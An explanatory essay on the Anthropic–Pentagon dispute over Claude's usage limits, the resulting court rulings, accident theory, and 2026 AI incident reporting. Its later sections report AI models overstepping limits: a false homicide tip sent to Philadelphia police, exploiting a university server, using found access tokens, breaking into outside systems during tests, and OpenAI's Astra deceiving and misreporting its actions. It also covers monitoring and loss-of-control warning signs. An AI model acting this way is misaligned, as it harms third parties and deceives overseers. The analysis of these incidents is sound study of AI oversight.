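American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, under a programme that also included Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

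That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael at the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans when they wrote the existing laws, a concern he developed in his January essay.

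Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December shows why the Pentagon was worried. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming attack has no time to make that call. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael thought it was asking for a role in approving operations.

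On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei answered publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

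### The ban and the war with Iran

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

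The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and American forces continued to use Claude in it, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phase-out period allowed this. Anthropic's two limits wouldn't have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the target.

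Refusing didn't ruin Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, under 1% of the $14 billion in annual revenue the company was on course for in February. By May it was on course for more than $47 billion, according to Harris and Cho. But Anthropic feared the wider ban on contractors would cost it billions more. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

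### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August.

The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin held that this means covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she found no evidence that it would commit sabotage.

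Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. She cited the memorandum that justified the designation, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". She thought other evidence also undermined the claim that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security, and agencies were still working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

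Officials had also skipped required steps. They never explained which milder measures they had considered. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the department's intelligence chief. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

Lin did not rule that the Pentagon had to buy Claude. She wrote that it was free to choose another supplier.

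### The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause the second designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges thought possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing military technology during a war.

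On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulating a product doesn't require a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude not to do certain things was enough to count as manipulation. The majority accepted that the narrower statute Lin considered did require hostile intent and that she had reasonably found none.

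So the two courts didn't contradict each other about what counts as a supply chain risk, but they disagreed about why the government acted. The majority saw a contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. It also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth could reasonably choose a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

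Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to stop hostile acts such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review warns that the ruling could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

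Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by then. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while other agencies may still buy it.

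### Could a model refuse during an operation?

The majority's strongest argument was about reliability. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

There was some evidence for this, but it was thin. Part of it was the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Another part was a dispute about a military operation overseas. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Anthropic had asserted that the operation would violate its terms. In Lin's milder account, an Anthropic executive talking with another supplier had questioned the use of Claude, and Amodei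 then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

At first, Michael also claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the government still argued that Anthropic could secretly train a model to follow the company's moral views before delivering it.

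Testing can reduce that worry but can't remove it. If the military gave a model 3,000 realistic requests and it wrongly refused none, the true rate of such refusals would probably be below 0.1%. At 20,000 requests a day, the model could still wrongly refuse up to 20. Parnas's objection also applies, since a model might refuse in a situation that nobody thought to test.

None of this is unique to Anthropic. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The remaining question was whether the supplier could be trusted. A supplier that has publicly argued for limits may be more likely to build in hidden ones, or it may be more candid than its competitors. Neither court had direct evidence of hidden limits.

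### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The journalist Sam Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents through a lawsuit and describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Under 2025 contracts worth up to $200 million each, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all promised to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the companies' engineers would work closely with the military. A developer should learn more about the intended use this way than by simply selling software, at least while its engineers are still building the system.

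The four companies' 2025 contracts therefore had broadly similar terms. The differences came later, over classified networks, where the public evidence is poor. Many pages are heavily redacted, and by September the only contract for classified work that the government had released was OpenAI's.

By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. OpenAI had said in March that its technology wouldn't be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Google and SpaceX didn't answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about their deals. An anonymous source said one company's agreement required human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, but didn't name the company, according to Newsmax's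 *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

OpenAI's limits sound close to Anthropic's, and Michael said guardrails were negotiable with every company. The difference may lie in who decides what a limit means. Suppose a contract forbids only *unlawful* mass surveillance. If the law lets the government buy the location records of millions of people from a data broker, the contract lets a model analyse them. Amodei worried about this sort of loophole, and in a leaked memo he dismissed OpenAI's deal as mostly "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, but legal experts also doubt that OpenAI's limits mean much unless the contract spells them out, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

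The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that the document containing this phrase is an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

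### A safeguard or an unaccountable power?

Some people see a company's refusal as a useful safeguard. The company knows how its model fails, and it may be the only outsider that hears about a secret use before it happens. If it refuses publicly, voters and legislators can at least debate the use. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it was refusing to provide a service rather than forbidding the military to act.

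Others think no company should have this power, because nobody elected its executives. Michael said after the September ruling that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic could also change its limits, as Google and OpenAI changed theirs. A different executive could use the same power for a worse purpose, for example by training a model to be unhelpful in defending Taiwan because the company sells a lot in China.

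How much a company's refusal can prevent, and how much power it gives the company, both depend on how many suppliers there are. If eight companies each had an 80% chance of refusing some dangerous use, and decided independently, the chance that all eight would refuse is only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. One company's refusal would then do little to prevent the use and would give that company little power. If only one company could do the work, its refusal would be much more effective, but also much harder to reconcile with democracy.

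Punishing refusal makes the safeguard even weaker. If Anthropic's punishment cut each company's chance of refusing to 40%, the chance that all eight would refuse would fall below 0.1%. Even people who think Anthropic was wrong have a serious reason to object to the designation, because the Pentagon could have bought from another company without labelling Anthropic a threat.

The Pentagon has a good case for requiring suppliers to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse. A buyer who knows about a restriction before signing can plan around it or choose another supplier, but it is too late to do either if soldiers first discover the restriction during a battle.

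Congress could settle much of the argument by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Elected officials would then be making the rules, as Michael demands, and Amodei has already asked for legislation on surveillance. Someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general, would still have to check the military's records, because a supplier can't see how the military uses its model.

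## Are early mistakes noticed and corrected in time?

An inspector who can read military records might find errors that a supplier never sees, but finding an error doesn't correct it. Learning from a mistake takes at least four steps:

1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Someone finds the cause.
3. The finding reaches people with the authority to act.
4. Those people change the system.

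They also have to finish before the harm becomes permanent. In the Minab school case, an analyst noticed in 2019 that a building had changed, but the remark never reached commanders.

An organisation can be fairly good at every step of correcting mistakes and still fail to correct most of them. If there are four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the organisation corrects only about 41% of its mistakes (0.8⁴) at the first attempt. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether well-run organisations can do much better than this with dangerous technology.

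### Why Perrow thought some accidents were unavoidable

Charles Perrow developed his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The reactor was losing water, but they thought it had too much, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody found the open valve for more than two hours.

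Each of these faults was minor, and engineers had planned for most of them separately. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Its parts could affect each other in ways that nobody had foreseen or could easily see, which he called complex interaction. These effects also spread quickly, with little slack, which he called tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to correct an error in the timetable, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would sooner or later have an accident, however careful people were.

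Perrow didn't think better management would prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators of a complex system need freedom to work out what is happening, but operators of a tightly coupled one need strict drills because they have no time to think. Extra safety devices help with known faults but give the system more parts that can interact. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power but keep and improve technologies such as air travel and chemical plants.

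The flash crash fits his theory well, since the selling program and the high-speed traders each worked roughly as designed but together caused the damage. But "sooner or later" doesn't specify a time, so the theory is more useful for predicting where surprises will happen than how often.

### How some organisations avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to fail much less often than Perrow's theory implies, including air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations.

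Jets land about a minute apart on an aircraft carrier's moving deck, among fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are barely out of school. Any sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. When the work speeds up, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and the normal chain of command resumes afterwards. Researchers offer this as an answer to Perrow's claim that an organisation can't combine strict drills with freedom to improvise.

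These organisations also reward people for admitting mistakes. The management researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation in front of the crew.

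Airlines had to build a similar habit across their whole industry. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood permission to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

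In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licences. Accidents and crimes aren't protected. The system helps findings reach people who can act on them, but it doesn't ensure that they do.

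In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight software that relied on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. By December American regulators had estimated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and a second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

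### What nuclear near misses show

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, he expected the record to support the high-reliability researchers. But he found many close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They were running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

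Tests had caused false alarms twice, 17 years apart. After the second, the command built a separate centre for testing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms within four days.

A supporter of high-reliability theory can reply that people caught every one of these errors, using independent sensors. Sagan answers that secrecy and fear of blame kept the military from learning as much as it should have, and that some of the escapes involved luck. Both arguments are plausible. Airlines, unlike nuclear forces, also have millions of ordinary flights to learn from.

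AI agents are more like airlines in this respect, because developers can run them thousands of times and keep a transcript of every step. Two cases from 2026 show how much AI companies learned from doing this.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

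Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, type in personal information or make destructive submissions, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, written by a law professor who studies AI governance, explains that Claude treated anything not on this list as acceptable. A person would have known, without being told, not to invent a witness statement as Claude did.

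Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and stopped that test. Philadelphia police say the company told them on 7 October, while ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that it did so on 8 October, after technical checks. The police had not known until then. They called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

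The tip did no known harm, because the police website's system marked it as spam and detectives never saw it. Officials didn't explain why it went to spam, so this may have been luck. Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that police staff also vet every tip before anyone follows it up, but they didn't vet this one because it had already gone to spam.

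Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the tip along with several other actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands there.
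- An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, it submitted the real form instead.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to get data that normally cost money.

Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It blamed most of them on what it calls persistence, which is Claude working around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, some training had rewarded such workarounds, and the company is removing or fixing that training.

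This doesn't explain the false tip very well, since Claude faced no obstacle and no instruction forbade the form. Training a model to stop at obstacles might not fix that error.

Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring works. It built software to detect and block such actions, and in tests the software blocked all the reported cases. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about those cases, so a better test would use ones they had never seen.

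Anthropic had needed several attempts to find the more serious incidents, in which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

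Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that that search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found nothing else as severe. Preparing material for an outsider exposed the mistake, which is a good argument for outside review even when the company means well.

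### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

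The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose its actions. Astra also did worse on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra was less prone than earlier models to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be related to the safety concerns, because a model that rarely gives up is more useful but may also be more inclined to go around a restriction, as Claude did. OpenAI hasn't established that this was the cause.

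OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra is good evidence for the view that institutions will learn. The company found a fault before it could harm customers, and gave up a launch in a very competitive market. The decision may have been easier because OpenAI's models had already caused trouble. In July, two of them reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and another accessed an Australian health database. The week before it shelved Astra, OpenAI said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

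Those incidents also show the limits of testing before release. A test that connects an agent to the real world can harm people who aren't customers and never agreed to take part.

### Who has to report a failure

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code sets reporting deadlines for the developers that sign it, including two days for the worst infrastructure failures and ten for a death. A separate reporting duty for high-risk uses, such as police face matching, doesn't start until December 2027.

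California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Breaking the law can cost a company up to $1 million.

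The Philadelphia tip probably met neither law's definition, so Anthropic could have kept quiet about it. Even if one of the laws had applied, a deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference, because 72 of the 81 days before police heard about the tip had passed before Anthropic noticed it. To shorten those 72 days, a law would have to require companies to search their records.

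The wording of such laws determines whether they cover a company's own use of its models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals, and found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The AI Act exempts some research and testing on products that aren't yet on sale.

Neither law covers much military or intelligence use. The AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Developers also can't report problems on classified networks if they have no way to see them. Armed forces investigate their own failures but can keep the results secret, as the Pentagon has done with Minab.

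The US government is considering wider rules. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The New York Times put the number at 20. The force has already called notification "not optional" but named no penalties for late reports, as RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points out.

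Clayton told companies that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". That is reasonable, but a company that expects punishment for every failure has a reason not to look for failures. Aviation's compromise could work here too, with the government treating companies leniently if they promptly report unintended actions and punishing them if they hide such actions or make no serious effort to find them.

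### Four mistakes compared

| Mistake | Time until someone noticed | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike, 2026 | The record was wrong for about a decade. After the strike, investigators concluded within 11 days that the US was responsible. | Under ten months for new checks in Maven. The replacement database is years late. |
| Detroit wrongful arrest, 2020 | About a day | Nearly four and a half years for new rules on arrests |
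| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | Half an hour for most prices, weeks for the first new trading halts, about three years for better ones |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | 72 days | The same day for that test, 11 days for the wider internet cutoff. Changes to training continue. |

Delays can come in noticing a mistake or in correcting it. Detroit's police knew almost at once that they had the wrong man, but changed their rules only after a long lawsuit. Anthropic acted quickly once it found the tip, but took more than two months to find it. In the flash crash, investors could see their losses immediately, and regulators had the power to change the rules for everyone.

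Four cases can't show how well society corrects its mistakes in general. Even if society failed to correct half its mistakes, it would correct four in a row about 6% of the time. The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because a mistake that nobody has noticed can't appear in the table. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed.

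How long a correction took also depends on when we start counting. The military found its error at Minab within days of the missile strike, but the useful time to find it was during the years when the school was wrongly recorded as a military site. Corrections also differ in how much harm they can undo, since a stock exchange can reverse a bad trade but the deaths of 120 children are permanent.

A fair study would take a random sample of incidents from company transcripts, police records and military files. It would also include incidents still uncorrected when the study ended, since leaving them out would make correction look faster than it is.

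### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some errors could end society's ability to learn from mistakes. If an AI adviser's bad warning led to a nuclear exchange, investigators might find the cause, but too late to help. After a seizure of power, there might be nobody left who could force a correction. A developer can't recall an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, though people can still build defences against it. In Collingridge's dilemma, correction remains possible but gradually becomes too expensive.

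Society has to learn about errors like these from smaller failures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale of warnings for loss of control over AI, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental failure of the means of control). The warning signs include behaviour such as deception or acquiring resources without permission. In 2025 the institute ran two exercises about an emergency at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

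Small failures are most useful when they share a cause with large ones. A model that submits a real form because the practice copy won't load has ignored a limit on its task. The same tendency could be disastrous in a model that helps run a power grid or a weapon, so engineers have good reason to remove it while its effects are still minor.

But people can misread a near miss as proof of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several shuttle flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An AI company that reports dozens of incidents with minimal impact could also come to regard them as acceptable.

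The rate of small failures may also be a poor measure of the risk of large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries. But injuries from falls and cuts are little help in predicting whether a tower of fuel will overflow. Similarly, a low rate of false matches by face-recognition cameras is little evidence of whether a government will use them against its opponents.

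Near misses can help militaries prevent escalation to war, but they expose only some of the possible failures. The false alarm of 1979 led the American military to separate its tests from its live warning system, but a faulty chip then caused the next false alarms. Two countries with automated forces could each test their own software thoroughly and still not know how the two systems would react to each other. Joint exercises or shared incident reports would help, though neither side would want to reveal much.

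A seizure of power would probably give the least technical warning, because the software would work and its planners would hide their intentions. Earlier signs would be changes to rules and staffing, such as an order that lets one official command most of an army's robots, or the dismissal of the auditors who check whom the robots obey. Legislators and courts could reverse those changes, but only while officials and soldiers still followed their decisions.
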